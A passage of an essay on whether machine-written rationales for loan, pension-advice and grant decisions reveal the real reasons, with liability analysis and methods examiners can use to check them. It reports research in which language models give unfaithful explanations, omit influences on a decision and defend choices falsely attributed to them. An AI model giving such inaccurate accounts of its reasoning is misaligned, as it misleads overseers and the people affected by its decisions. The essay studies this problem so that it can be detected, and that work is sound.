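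The researchers changed the models' internal activity rather than the notes, so their experiment doesn't show how often race affects such judgments in practice. Their prompt also asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the stated reasons couldn't have shaped it. A hospital or lender that asks for a decision before a reason uses the same order.

A correct decision doesn't show that the stated reasons are faithful to how the machine made it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

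### How much an explanation still tells a reader

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their questions included whether an employee would leave a company and whether a patient had heart disease. They gave other models the answer to one case, with or without the explanation, and asked them to predict the answer to a case that differed in one or two details. They measured

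(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers predict 70% of cases correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations removed 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30). Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information specific to how that model decides.

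But 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though either answer would look principled in a file on its own.

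These results put the likelihood ratio of an agent's rationale somewhat above 1, at least as evidence about how the agent decides. The evidence is less encouraging on whether a rationale shows that the decision was sound. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people rated models' reasoning about European human rights cases. Across 60 rated answers, the comprehensiveness of the reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model correctly predicted the court's decision.

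### Reasons for opposite decisions

A direct test would be to give a model Ms Novak's file twice, once with the decision "approved" and once with "declined", and ask for a rationale each time. Experienced lenders would then rate both rationales without knowing the real decision. If they found both equally convincing, an examiner could not use either one to tell which decision was right.

The closest experiment is *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which used everyday questions instead of loans. A model wrote one argument that an answer was plausible and another that it wasn't. People rated the same answer differently depending on which arguments they had read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) finds that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions but didn't make their decisions meaningfully more accurate.

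Models don't always defend a decision attributed to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 models to choose the better of two texts, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six did so in 4 to 33% of trials. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 praised text B for steering the discussion towards a solution and called A unhelpful. When told it had preferred A, the model argued that A was stronger because it addressed the user's request directly.

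The models could still see their original reasoning. When Wu instead had them record only their choice at first, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the wrong choice in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%, although six models still almost never did. An agent would similarly have no original reasoning to consult if a lender kept only the word "declined" and asked for its reasons a year later.

Rationales for bad decisions may still be worse in ways a careful reader could notice. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) examines the reasons AI judges gave for verdicts that people disagreed with. Most of these rationales (65.8%) supported the judge's own verdict coherently, but they covered fewer of the points people had raised than rationales for correct verdicts did. An examiner could notice the missing points only if they knew which ones to expect.

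The same problem arises when a model explains a person's decision. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that models can be "persuasive narrators" of human decisions without identifying what caused them. He distinguishes predicting what somebody will choose, writing a plausible reason for it, and explaining why they chose it. A model might correctly predict that a loan officer would decline Ms Novak and write a sensible paragraph about her repayments, when the officer was deferring to the branch manager. Neither the prediction nor the paragraph would show what the officer had in mind. Wang suggests checking what happens to the explanation when the model doesn't know the decision or receives the wrong one. His paper reports no new data.

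### People make up reasons too

People do badly on similar tests. Wu describes a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and they instead cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

Wu also ran the swapped-choice test on 50 people. They chose the better of two AI-written texts and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the screen showed them the text they had rejected. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and their justifications for the swapped texts were as long as those for their real choices and took as long to write. Most of the models did better, though they had access to both texts during the justification step and the people didn't.

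A loan officer's signed reasons for declining Ms Novak might be no more faithful than the agent's. Critics of government agencies' records have long complained that some officials decide first and assemble their reasons afterwards. US administrative law calls a stated reason that differs from the real one a pretext, and The Regulatory Review's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* compares pretext with the problem of AI explanations. In the essay *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad considers the objection that critics hold models to a standard most people would fail, since people also forget what they said and gloss over contradictions.

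This objection is right that a lender shouldn't reject an agent merely because its reasons are imperfect. But human failings don't make the agent's rationale better evidence. They suggest that examiners were already giving official reasons too much credit, except where somebody had checked those reasons against something else.

### Running the decision again

If an agent declined Ms Novak, an examiner can run her file again without the branch manager's line, provided the lender kept the same version of the model, its instructions and settings, and everything the agent read. The examiner can't rerun a loan officer's decision this way. A regulator could give matched files to 100 officers and add the line to half of them, but that would show whether such lines influence officers in general, not why a particular officer declined Ms Novak.

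The examiner should first run the unchanged file, because many systems add some randomness and can give different answers to the same input. In Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, the models always picked the most probable next token, and none of 1,264 repeat runs changed the answer. If the lender's agent varies, the examiner needs many runs of each version. These figures are invented:

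| Version of Ms Novak's file | Declined, out of 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 |
| Without the manager's line | 8 |
| Manager's line replaced by an irrelevant sentence | 10 |
| With lower repayments, manager's line kept | 12 |

The second row shows that the line mattered, and the third shows that not just any extra sentence would have had the same effect. The last row supports the logged reason, because the agent usually approves the loan when her repayments are lower. The rationale was therefore partly right, but it left out the line's effect.

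Rastogi's experiment shows why the irrelevant sentence is necessary. Models chose between possible answers to a quiz question, each with a short profile, and named a fact they said a rejected option's profile lacked. One model rejected a film because the profile didn't mention its director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model picked that film. But in only one of three sets of tests did adding the missing fact to the rejected option change the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence there. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the option the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that the profile did contain, which an examiner could discover without running any tests.

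Changing one fact at a time can also miss an influence. If the manager's line and Ms Novak's repayments were each enough to make the agent decline, deleting the line alone would change nothing, and an examiner might wrongly conclude that it played no part. The family's assets and home raised the same problem in the housing example. Pawar and colleagues ran a second test that helps here, in which they kept one fact and hid the others to see whether that fact alone was enough to produce the same choice. For the loan, the examiner could lower the repayments first and then test the file with and without the manager's line.

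The examiner also has to suspect the right input. An examiner who tests Ms Novak's age, postcode and surname and finds that none of them affected the decision still doesn't know whether a line from the branch manager did. And if the lender has replaced the model since the decision, running her file on the new version shows only how the new version decides.

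## Who is liable for a machine-written rationale and whether that keeps it honest

Few examiners will have what they need to rerun an agent's decision, but they can still learn from a statement that took no effort to write if making a false one carries a serious penalty. A traveller takes a second to tick "nothing to declare", and customs officers can put some trust in the tick because smugglers risk a fine. Similarly, if an adviser could lose their career for inventing a talk with a client about guaranteed income, a report that mentions the talk is some evidence that it happened, even when a language model wrote the report.

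### Honesty without effort

The costly signalling hypothesis in biology holds that animal signals are honest because they are costly to send. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that a signal can be free and still be honest, even when the sender and the receiver want different things. They constructed outcomes in the two standard models of costly signalling where honest senders lose nothing by signalling. Honesty in these outcomes depends on what a sender would lose by sending a signal that didn't match its true condition. They applied this to human language, where words take very little effort to produce.

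Punishment is one way to create that cost. In Stephenson's model, OSHA had to spend heavily on its record even when its rule was good. With punishment, an honest author faces no penalty, and if the threat works, regulators rarely have to carry it out. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the threat works, since a regulator may issue few fines because it has deterred false reports or because it is missing them.

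Falsifying a report doesn't pay when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the false report.

An adviser's chance of being caught for a false report is the share of files that examiners open multiplied by the share of false reports they recognise in those files. Suppose an adviser gains £5,000 by inventing a reason for an unsuitable sale and would pay £200,000 if caught. If examiners open 5% of files and recognise 60% of the false reports in them, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.60 × £200,000, or £6,000, so the adviser would expect to lose money by lying. If smoother prose cuts recognition to 40%, the expected penalty falls to £4,000, which is less than the gain.

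| Illustrative case, with a £5,000 gain | Files opened | False reports recognised | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write | 5% | 60% | £200,000 | £6,000 |
| Machines write | 5% | 40% | £200,000 | £4,000 |
| Machines write, examiners open more files | 7.5% | 40% | £200,000 | £6,000 |
| Machines write, higher penalty | 5% | 40% | £300,000 | £6,000 |
| People write, penalty arrives after seven years | 5% | 60% | £142,000 in today's money | £4,260 |
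| People write, adviser has only £100,000 | 5% | 60% | £100,000 | £3,000 |

The tipping point in this example is a recognition rate of 50%. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate for compliance files, with or without machine-generated text, so the example shows only that a moderate drop could matter. A regulator could restore the original threat by opening 50% more files or raising the penalty by 50%. The last two rows do not involve language models. Pension complaints arrive so late that an adviser who discounts the future by 5% a year would already find the false report worthwhile.

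Higher penalties also hurt honest advisers if examiners make mistakes. If examiners wrongly punish 2% of the honest reports they open, an honest adviser faces an expected loss of £200 per report at the original penalty and £300 at the higher one. Even a loss of this size would lead some advisers to turn away clients whose cases are hard to explain.

### Firm, signatory, supervisor and vendor

The person who gains from a false report is often not the one who pays for it. Suppose £1,500 of the £5,000 goes to the adviser as a bonus and the firm keeps £3,500. If an examiner catches the false report, the firm pays the £200,000 and the adviser loses a job worth £40,000 in future earnings. At the original 3% chance of being caught, the firm expects to lose £6,000, which is more than its £3,500, so it wants honest reports. The adviser expects to lose £1,200, which is less than the £1,500 bonus, and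 so still has an incentive to write a false report.

When the chance falls to 2%, the firm's expected loss is £4,000, and it still wants honest reports. Making the firm liable can therefore keep reports honest even when they are better written, but only if the firm can tell when its own staff's well-written reports are dishonest.

Financial regulators mostly hold the firm liable, whatever tool it uses. In response to a consultation about mortgages, some respondents asked for defined standards on liability for AI-generated advice. The FCA answered that two existing frameworks, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, could handle the risks (Tuahene, 2025, *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks*). The latter makes named managers answerable for their part of a firm, and the FCA can discipline a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps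 to prevent a breach there.

American regulators have taken a similar position. In June 2024 FINRA reminded brokerage firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. Those rules require firms to supervise their staff's work, so a supervisor who approves machine-written reports without checking them can also be at fault. SEC staff had said in 2017 that robo-advisers, which recommend investments through software, owe their clients the same duties as other registered advisers. The SEC later proposed a special rule on conflicts of interest in predictive software but withdrew it in June 2025, leaving only the general duties in place.

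The drafting-software vendor is the least exposed to liability, because it usually has a contract with the advice firm and no direct duty to the firm's clients. The firm can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but such contracts often limit the amount. The vendor's limited exposure is a weakness because it may be the party that could prevent false reports at the lowest cost, for example by making the software refuse to describe a conversation that doesn't appear in the notes. A firm that expects to pay for false reports has a reason to buy software that does this, though an adviser who expects the firm to pay has less reason to want it.

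These positions settle who answers for a bad report, but they don't make anyone more likely to notice one.

### The humanities grants

A US court has examined machine-written rationales in detail. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and public programmes. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and Colleen McMahon, a federal district judge in New York, ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) reconstructed who wrote the reasons for the cancellations and how.

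The DOGE Service, the cost-cutting office behind the plan to repeal regulations in 12-minute reviews, sent two young staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Neither had experience awarding grants. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated each grant by its connection to DEI. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as having no connection.

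He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra as connected to DEI. It also answered "Yes" for a series of talks about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a reading programme that served veterans in West Texas. Comparing those last two answers would have shown more about how the tool sorted grants than reading either explanation.

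Fox copied the explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. In all, the government cancelled 1,057 grants that the process had labelled as DEI.

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. Some were weak enough that he objected anyway. He wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if the stated rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component, but added that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. A more capable model would probably have given McDonald less to object to.

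DOGE staff then typed McDonald's name under the cancellation letters and sent them from addresses outside the agency. The letters gave different reasons again, including new funding priorities and a failure to comply with the terms of the grant. Grantees could not have learned from the letters who had made the decision or why. The signature can also mislead later readers. MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a university encyclopedia entry on the case, attributes the cancellations to McDonald, although McMahon found that he had been powerless.

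The court learned this history from documents the government produced later, not from the rationales. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which included evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT.

The government then argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether a DEI rationale made sense. The government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal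 protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them.

The attempt to shift responsibility to the software failed, but the consequences for the people involved were mild. McMahon cancelled the terminations and barred the government from repeating them on the same grounds, but she awarded no damages and didn't order immediate payment of the grants. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants in their official capacities, so they personally owed nothing under the judgment. In terms of the earlier formula, the examiners caught everything, but the penalty for the authors was close to zero.

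The case leaves open the hardest question, which is what follows when a signatory has no view at all. McMahon didn't have to decide it because Fox testified that he agreed with several of ChatGPT's classifications. She ruled on why the government cancelled the grants, which is a constitutional matter, and not on whether anyone had committed an offence by filing a poor or invented reason. A district court's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

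Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's commentary for companies, draws the broader lesson that a decision-maker can't choose a tool for a task and then blame it for the result. This seems right and matches what the financial regulators have said. Sidley also warns that human review may offer only limited protection if it is too superficial to catch errors, and that companies should expect courts to ask for their prompts. The firm sells advice on such risks, but the opinion supports it on both points.

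### Reasons that nobody held

The law often reserves its harshest penalties for people who say something they know to be false. Mr Doyle's machine-written report said that moderate growth would help his deposit keep up with house prices. If his adviser had never thought about house prices before reading the draft, everything in the report about Mr Doyle would still be true, but the implication that house prices led to the recommendation would be false.

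To prove a knowing falsehood, a regulator would have to show that the adviser knew the stated reason wasn't the real one. The adviser might truthfully reply that they read the paragraph, thought it made sense and signed it. Someone who makes up a reason themselves knows they are doing so, but an adviser using a model only has to agree with a draft, and a plausible draft is enough for that. Years later, the adviser may sincerely remember the reason as their own, much as people in Wu's experiment defended texts they had rejected.

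In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords defined fraud to include a false statement made without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true. An adviser who signs reports unread could fall within that definition, though one who skims them before signing probably wouldn't. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a sincere opinion in a share offering if the company left out facts about how it formed that opinion and the omission made the statement misleading. A similar rule for advisers could treat "we consider this fund suitable" as misleading if nobody had considered whether it was, but *Omnicare* doesn't establish such a rule.

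Rules that require an inquiry avoid the question of whether the signer believed the statement. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they first made a reasonable inquiry. *A Policy Is Not Evidence* (Kavalir, 2026) describes a motion by the Reaves Law Firm that, according to the firm's opponents, cited cases for points they didn't support and included invented quotations. The opponents found the same faults in the firm's next two filings.

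The court asked the firm what steps it had taken to verify the cases before citing them. The firm produced an email from one person to two others about mandatory AI training, but didn't show that any training had taken place. It also mentioned that its general counsel had left. The court noted that the lawyer the firm is named after had signed the filings himself, and it sanctioned the firm without needing to establish what he had believed.

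Kavalir, who founded the Judgment Assurance Institute, concludes that organisations should record what a reviewer looked at and what judgment they exercised. Such a record would have helped an honest firm in Reaves's position, but a model can also write one for a review that never happened. The faults in Reaves's filings were easier to expose than a false record would be, because anyone could look up the cases and see that the quotations weren't there.

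Enforcing a duty to inquire is also slightly different from penalizing an unfaithful reason. If Mrs Khan's fund was a sensible choice, she lost nothing, and her adviser is unlikely to be penalized for inventing the reason afterwards.

Liability for bad advice may even encourage persuasive reports. If a firm must compensate Mr Doyle whatever its report contains, it has a reason to advise him better, which raises the share of sound decisions, but no reason to avoid writing a convincing rationale for bad advice. Suppose he complains about a £10,000 loss, and a persuasive report cuts his chance of winning from 70% to 50%. The report saves the firm £2,000 on average, and a model can write it for pennies. The rationale itself is evidence only if a bad decision costs the firm more with a misleading report than with a frank one.

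### A duty to give the actual reasons

US lending law comes close to penalising unfaithful reasons directly. Under Regulation B, applicants refused credit are entitled to the specific, principal reasons. Under the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that a lender can't tick the nearest item on a sample form if that isn't the real reason.

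This standard requires what examiners want from an agent, and the lender's state of mind matters little. Ms Novak's lender told her it had refused her because of her repayments, but a branch manager's prediction had influenced the agent at least as much. If the lender were American, its letter would probably not meet the standard. It could lawfully leave out a minor factor, because it would have to give her only the principal reasons.

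But somebody has to discover that the stated reason wasn't the real one. Ms Novak has only the letter, which gives her no obvious ground for complaint. Suppose an examiner reruns one refusal in every 1,000 and always finds the missing factor. Even a $200,000 penalty then averages $200 per misleading letter. A lender might spend more than that to make its agent's reasons faithful, but the penalty alone gives it little incentive to.

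### Mortgage affidavits

In the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, employees of several large mortgage companies signed affidavits in bulk without reading them or knowing whether they were true, a practice that became known as robo-signing. In many states, a lender that wanted to repossess a home had to give the court an affidavit in which an employee swore, from personal knowledge, how much the borrower owed. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours.

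In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, most of it in relief for borrowers. The former president of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, went to prison for a scheme involving more than a million falsely signed papers. A supplier can therefore face severe punishment, at least when its own staff forge the signatures.

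The threat of perjury had not stopped the practice. Signing was quick, the documents looked in order, and judges with crowded dockets had little reason to question them. The practice came to light largely because homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers under oath.

Those lawyers had an advantage that an examiner of advice files often lacks, because the affidavit stated what the signer personally knew. One honest answer could show that this statement was false, even if the borrower owed the money. A suitability report contains no sworn account of what the adviser did. If advisers had to declare "I discussed paying off the mortgage with Mrs Khan before choosing this fund", an adviser who hadn't would know that the sentence was false, whoever drafted it. That would restore some of a signature's old force, but the declaration would quickly become boilerplate if nobody ever asked advisers about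 it.

### One prompt and many files

Robo-signing also suggests how automation could strengthen liability. When an adviser invents reasons by hand, he does it differently each time, so catching one false report reveals little about the others. But if a firm invents them with a standard prompt, an examiner who finds the prompt can reopen every file produced with it. Fox's question to ChatGPT exposed hundreds of decisions at once.

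In the earlier case, examiners open 5% of files and recognise 40% of the false reports they open, so each false report has a 2% chance of discovery. The table assumes that one discovery leads them to all the rest, and compares a fine of £200,000 per false file with fines capped at £500,000 in total.

| False files from one prompt (illustrative) | Chance that examiners catch at least one | Total gain | Expected fine, no limit | Expected fine, £500,000 limit |
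|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £5,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| 20 | 33% | £100,000 | £1.3 million | £166,000 |
| 200 | 98% | £1 million | £39 million | £491,000 |

A single false report is profitable, as before, but 20 are not under either kind of fine. With 200, discovery is almost certain, but the firm still profits if the fine is capped or if bankruptcy would limit what it pays. Liability could therefore deter firms that automate false reports on a moderate scale fairly well, but fail to deter those that lie only occasionally or are large enough to treat fines as an expense.

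The calculation depends on examiners being able to trace one false report back to the prompt. A firm that expects this has a reason not to keep its prompts. In the humanities case, the scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for failing to preserve messages from the weeks before the cancellations. She refused because they hadn't shown that the loss harmed their case or that anyone had meant to keep the messages from them. Under the federal rule she applied, the most severe sanctions require proof of that intent. If losing a prompt harms a firm less than producing it would, the firms with the most damaging prompts will be the least likely to have kept them.

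## What examiners can still check when every file reads well

Penalties deter false reports only if examiners detect the false reports, which takes time. A language model can reduce the time needed to write a suitability report from an afternoon to a few minutes, but an examiner may still take as long as before to compare that report with the client's form, a bank statement and a long call recording.

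Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how readers in this position treat academic papers. Each author has a reputation, which is the chance that a paper of theirs is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, use it unchecked, or check it and use it only if it is correct. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper, loses 2 from using an incorrect one, and loses 0.2 for each check. Readers then check authors with reputations between 20% and 90%, ignore those below that range, and trust those above it.

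When writing takes less effort, authors produce more papers, but readers have no more time to check them. Readers then give up a more valuable check elsewhere each time they check a paper. When the value they give up is 0.5, they check only authors whose chance of being reliable is between 50% and 75%. As the effort of writing approaches zero, this range narrows to a point at about 67%, and readers trust everybody above it, ignore everybody below it and check almost nothing. AI widens the range again only if it reduces the time needed for checking by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing.

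A regulator who followed this rule would stop opening the files of well-regarded firms, and those firms could then file whatever they liked. Opening some files at random would prevent this, though most would be fine.

Readers could also leave the checking to a language model. Kuhle considers a large literature on a single question. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, while the other papers all copy one AI's answer. A summary of the majority view is then reliable as long as fewer than 37.5% of the papers are copies. If the same AI also reviews the papers and accepts only half of those that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, then whenever the AI is wrong, most accepted papers share its error even if nobody has used AI to write, because the AI has rejected most of the papers that could have corrected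 it.

Something similar could happen in compliance. Suppose a firm's model and a regulator's model both rate a fund of shares as good protection for a house deposit. The regulator's model would pass Mr Doyle's report, and might flag a careful adviser who recommended a savings account. Using models from different suppliers may not help much. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

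Achim reaches a similarly gloomy result for journals. Beyond some point, making papers easier to produce means that more reviewing time goes to weak papers, reviewers volunteer less time, and the amount of verified knowledge stops growing or falls. The same technology would not have this effect if editors could observe quality directly. Achim also cites evidence that manuscripts written with language models tend to have less success getting published the more sophisticated their writing is, the reverse of the pattern among human-written ones.

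Both models concern research papers, and nobody seems to have tested them on compliance files. Unlike volunteer peer reviewers, regulators' staff are paid and can demand the records behind a report. A firm also writes one report per recommendation, so machine generation may increase the length of its files more than their number.

### Two hundred pages in reply to eight

The Financial Ombudsman Service has already received very long machine-written documents, though mostly from people complaining about firms. In its February 2026 response to the Mills Review, the FCA's review of AI's long-term impact on retail finance, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the replies to its initial assessments of complaints. The estimate came from an early analysis of a small sample.

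AI may have made some of these replies clearer, and the service thinks it can help people who struggle to write. Other replies were long and incoherent, or cited laws and earlier ombudsman decisions that didn't exist. Professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of a client's compensation, had sent submissions of about 200 pages in reply to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. At two minutes a page, a caseworker would need nearly seven hours to read one, before checking anything in it. Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, writes in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that this checking delays outcomes for everyone.

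This shows that a reader with a duty to consider what people send can't ignore a long document. It isn't evidence that advisers' files have become worse, because the service had received very few complaints about firms' own use of AI. The errors it describes are also fairly easy to expose, since a caseworker can look up a law. An examiner can't check a report built from a client's real details that way.

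### Tracing each fact to its source

An examiner can look for the record behind each factual statement in a rationale. This catches wrong figures, invented meetings and false claims, such as that a patient completed six weeks of physiotherapy. Software can do much of this checking, particularly if the rationale gives a source for each fact, so AI might cut the cost of checking as fast as it cuts the cost of writing. Comparing a number with a bank statement also leaves less room for the checker to repeat the writer's errors than asking a model whether the rationale is convincing.

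Mr Doyle's report would pass this test, because its facts were all correct. The test also misses errors in the source itself, such as a line pasted into the wrong chart. And if an adviser has a model write both the meeting note and the report, the two will agree.

Examiners can also trace in the other direction, listing the facts in the client's records and looking for any that the report leaves out. This might turn up Mr Doyle's house purchase in two years or Mrs Khan's £18,000 mortgage. A short report can't include everything, so somebody still has to judge which omissions matter. A regulator could make this easier by naming a few facts that every report must cover, such as the client's debts and when they need the money.

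### Records that somebody else keeps

Tracing fails when the decision-maker has also written the source. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) constructed an example record of a decision about how to label an item in a data set. Brandes wrote a true version, in which one labeller disagreed with the others, and a false version, in which they all agreed. Both passed four automatic checks for structure, completeness and consistency. Only an outside record, such as the labelling platform's own log, could expose the false one.

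For pension advice, outside records might include a letter from the scheme's administrator, a lender's statement or the phone company's record of a call. Examiners can use them to catch a fact that the adviser invented and repeated consistently in the firm's own papers, but not to find out why the adviser preferred one fund to another, because no outsider wrote that down.

Researchers have compared records in this way on a large scale. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must also send a version without personal data to a public database. In September 2026 the European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had made 43% of the decisions entirely by machine. The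 entries are mostly form fields and short texts, so they resemble boilerplate more than a language model's essays, but they are still an example of software filing reasons faster than anyone can read them.

The most common violation in the Commission's count was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Brandes had a language model grade 25 statements from 25 platforms and checked its grades. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that. One platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", into the required field for the facts. Another admitted that its team didn't know the date of the content and had entered the decision date instead so that the upload would work.

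The sample is tiny, and 23 of the statements came from one day, but it includes a good example of a checkable reason. One platform removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use, and anyone with a copy of the extension could test whether that was true.

Platforms also publish regular reports with totals for the same decisions, which should roughly match the totals in the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million database entries from eight platforms with the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

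| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

Some entries were implausible even without a second source to check them against. X, formerly Twitter, reported making almost all its decisions without automation and on the same day that users posted the content. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark any database entry as fully automated.

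Nobody had to read a rationale to make these comparisons, and they exposed problems that reading one statement at a time would have missed. But the platforms reported both sets of figures, so Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which is closer to the truth, why they differ, or whether a platform left some actions out of both. Part of the problem is that the form has no category for some actions on accounts, so Facebook and Instagram filed most of their entries under "other" and wrote in "account".

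An earlier comparison also suggests that mismatched records may not be a sign of concealment. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) found that Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations in one period, while the database held 12.6 million. In the next period, the report gave 18.5 million and the database held 23.7 million. This change in the gap's direction fits inconsistent definitions better than deliberate concealment, and Instagram did use "termination" in one place and "restriction" in the other.

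Sekwenz and colleagues also cite Instagram's admission, in its risk assessment, that some of the data it sent to the database had been generated later from logs rather than taken directly from the moderation process. An examiner of such entries would be reading a reconstruction of the decision.

### Testing predictions against what happened

A rationale often contains a prediction or a promise. Mrs Khan's might include a statement that she won't need the money for seven years, and a doctor's might include a plan to repeat a blood test. An examiner can check later whether the prediction came true or the promise was kept. Slight and colleagues did this when they searched patients' charts for the monitoring that prescribers had promised.

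A pattern of wrong predictions is more informative than a single one, which proves little because even a careful adviser can't foresee a client's divorce. Suppose an adviser's reports put the chance of an early withdrawal at 10% for each of 200 clients. About 20 clients should then withdraw early. If 50 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation unless a shared event, such as a large local employer closing, affected many of them at once.

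This check needs a prediction that could turn out wrong and a copy of it that the author can't change later. Clinical trials have both, because researchers use a public registry to record the main outcome they will measure. Brandes cites a study by Mathieu and colleagues that found discrepancies between registered and published main outcomes in 31% of adequately registered trials. Registration didn't prevent these discrepancies, but it let others notice them.

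Advisers who expect examiners to compare their predictions with what happened will write "the client may benefit from growth over time", which no event can contradict. Slow outcomes are a harder problem, because an examiner may have to wait until after the adviser's career has ended to check a prediction about retirement income. Promises about the near future, such as a review within a year, are therefore the most useful ones to test.

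### Asking the decision-maker

An examiner can also ring the adviser a week after a recommendation, before the adviser has reopened the file, and ask something the report doesn't answer, such as "What did Mrs Khan say when you raised her mortgage?" The adviser can usually say something about the conversation if they had it, but has to guess if they only approved a draft. The examiner can then ask Mrs Khan the same question.

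This would be practical for a sample of reports. A firm that writes 2,000 reports a year could select 2% of them for half-hour conversations, which would take the examiner 20 hours. An adviser who wrote 100 of those reports would have about an 87% chance of at least one conversation.

Questioning advisers works best soon after they give the advice. By the time a pension complaint arrives, an honest adviser may remember nothing about the case, and a dishonest one can prepare by studying the file. Questioning also favours confident speakers, as written rationales once favoured fluent writers. If an AI agent made the decision, asking it for its reasons only produces another rationale, so the examiner should question whoever approved the decision. Nobody seems to have measured how well such questioning would separate careful advisers from careless ones.

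### Comparing similar cases

Every report in a firm's files can be persuasive even when the decisions, taken together, make no sense. Suppose a firm advised 400 people, half of whom needed their money within three years while the other half could wait ten. If it recommended the same equity fund to 92% of each group, when clients needed their money didn't affect its advice, however often the reports refer to "your time horizon". An examiner could find this with a spreadsheet. When an AI agent made the decision, an examiner can test a single file in a similar way by changing one fact and rerunning the model.

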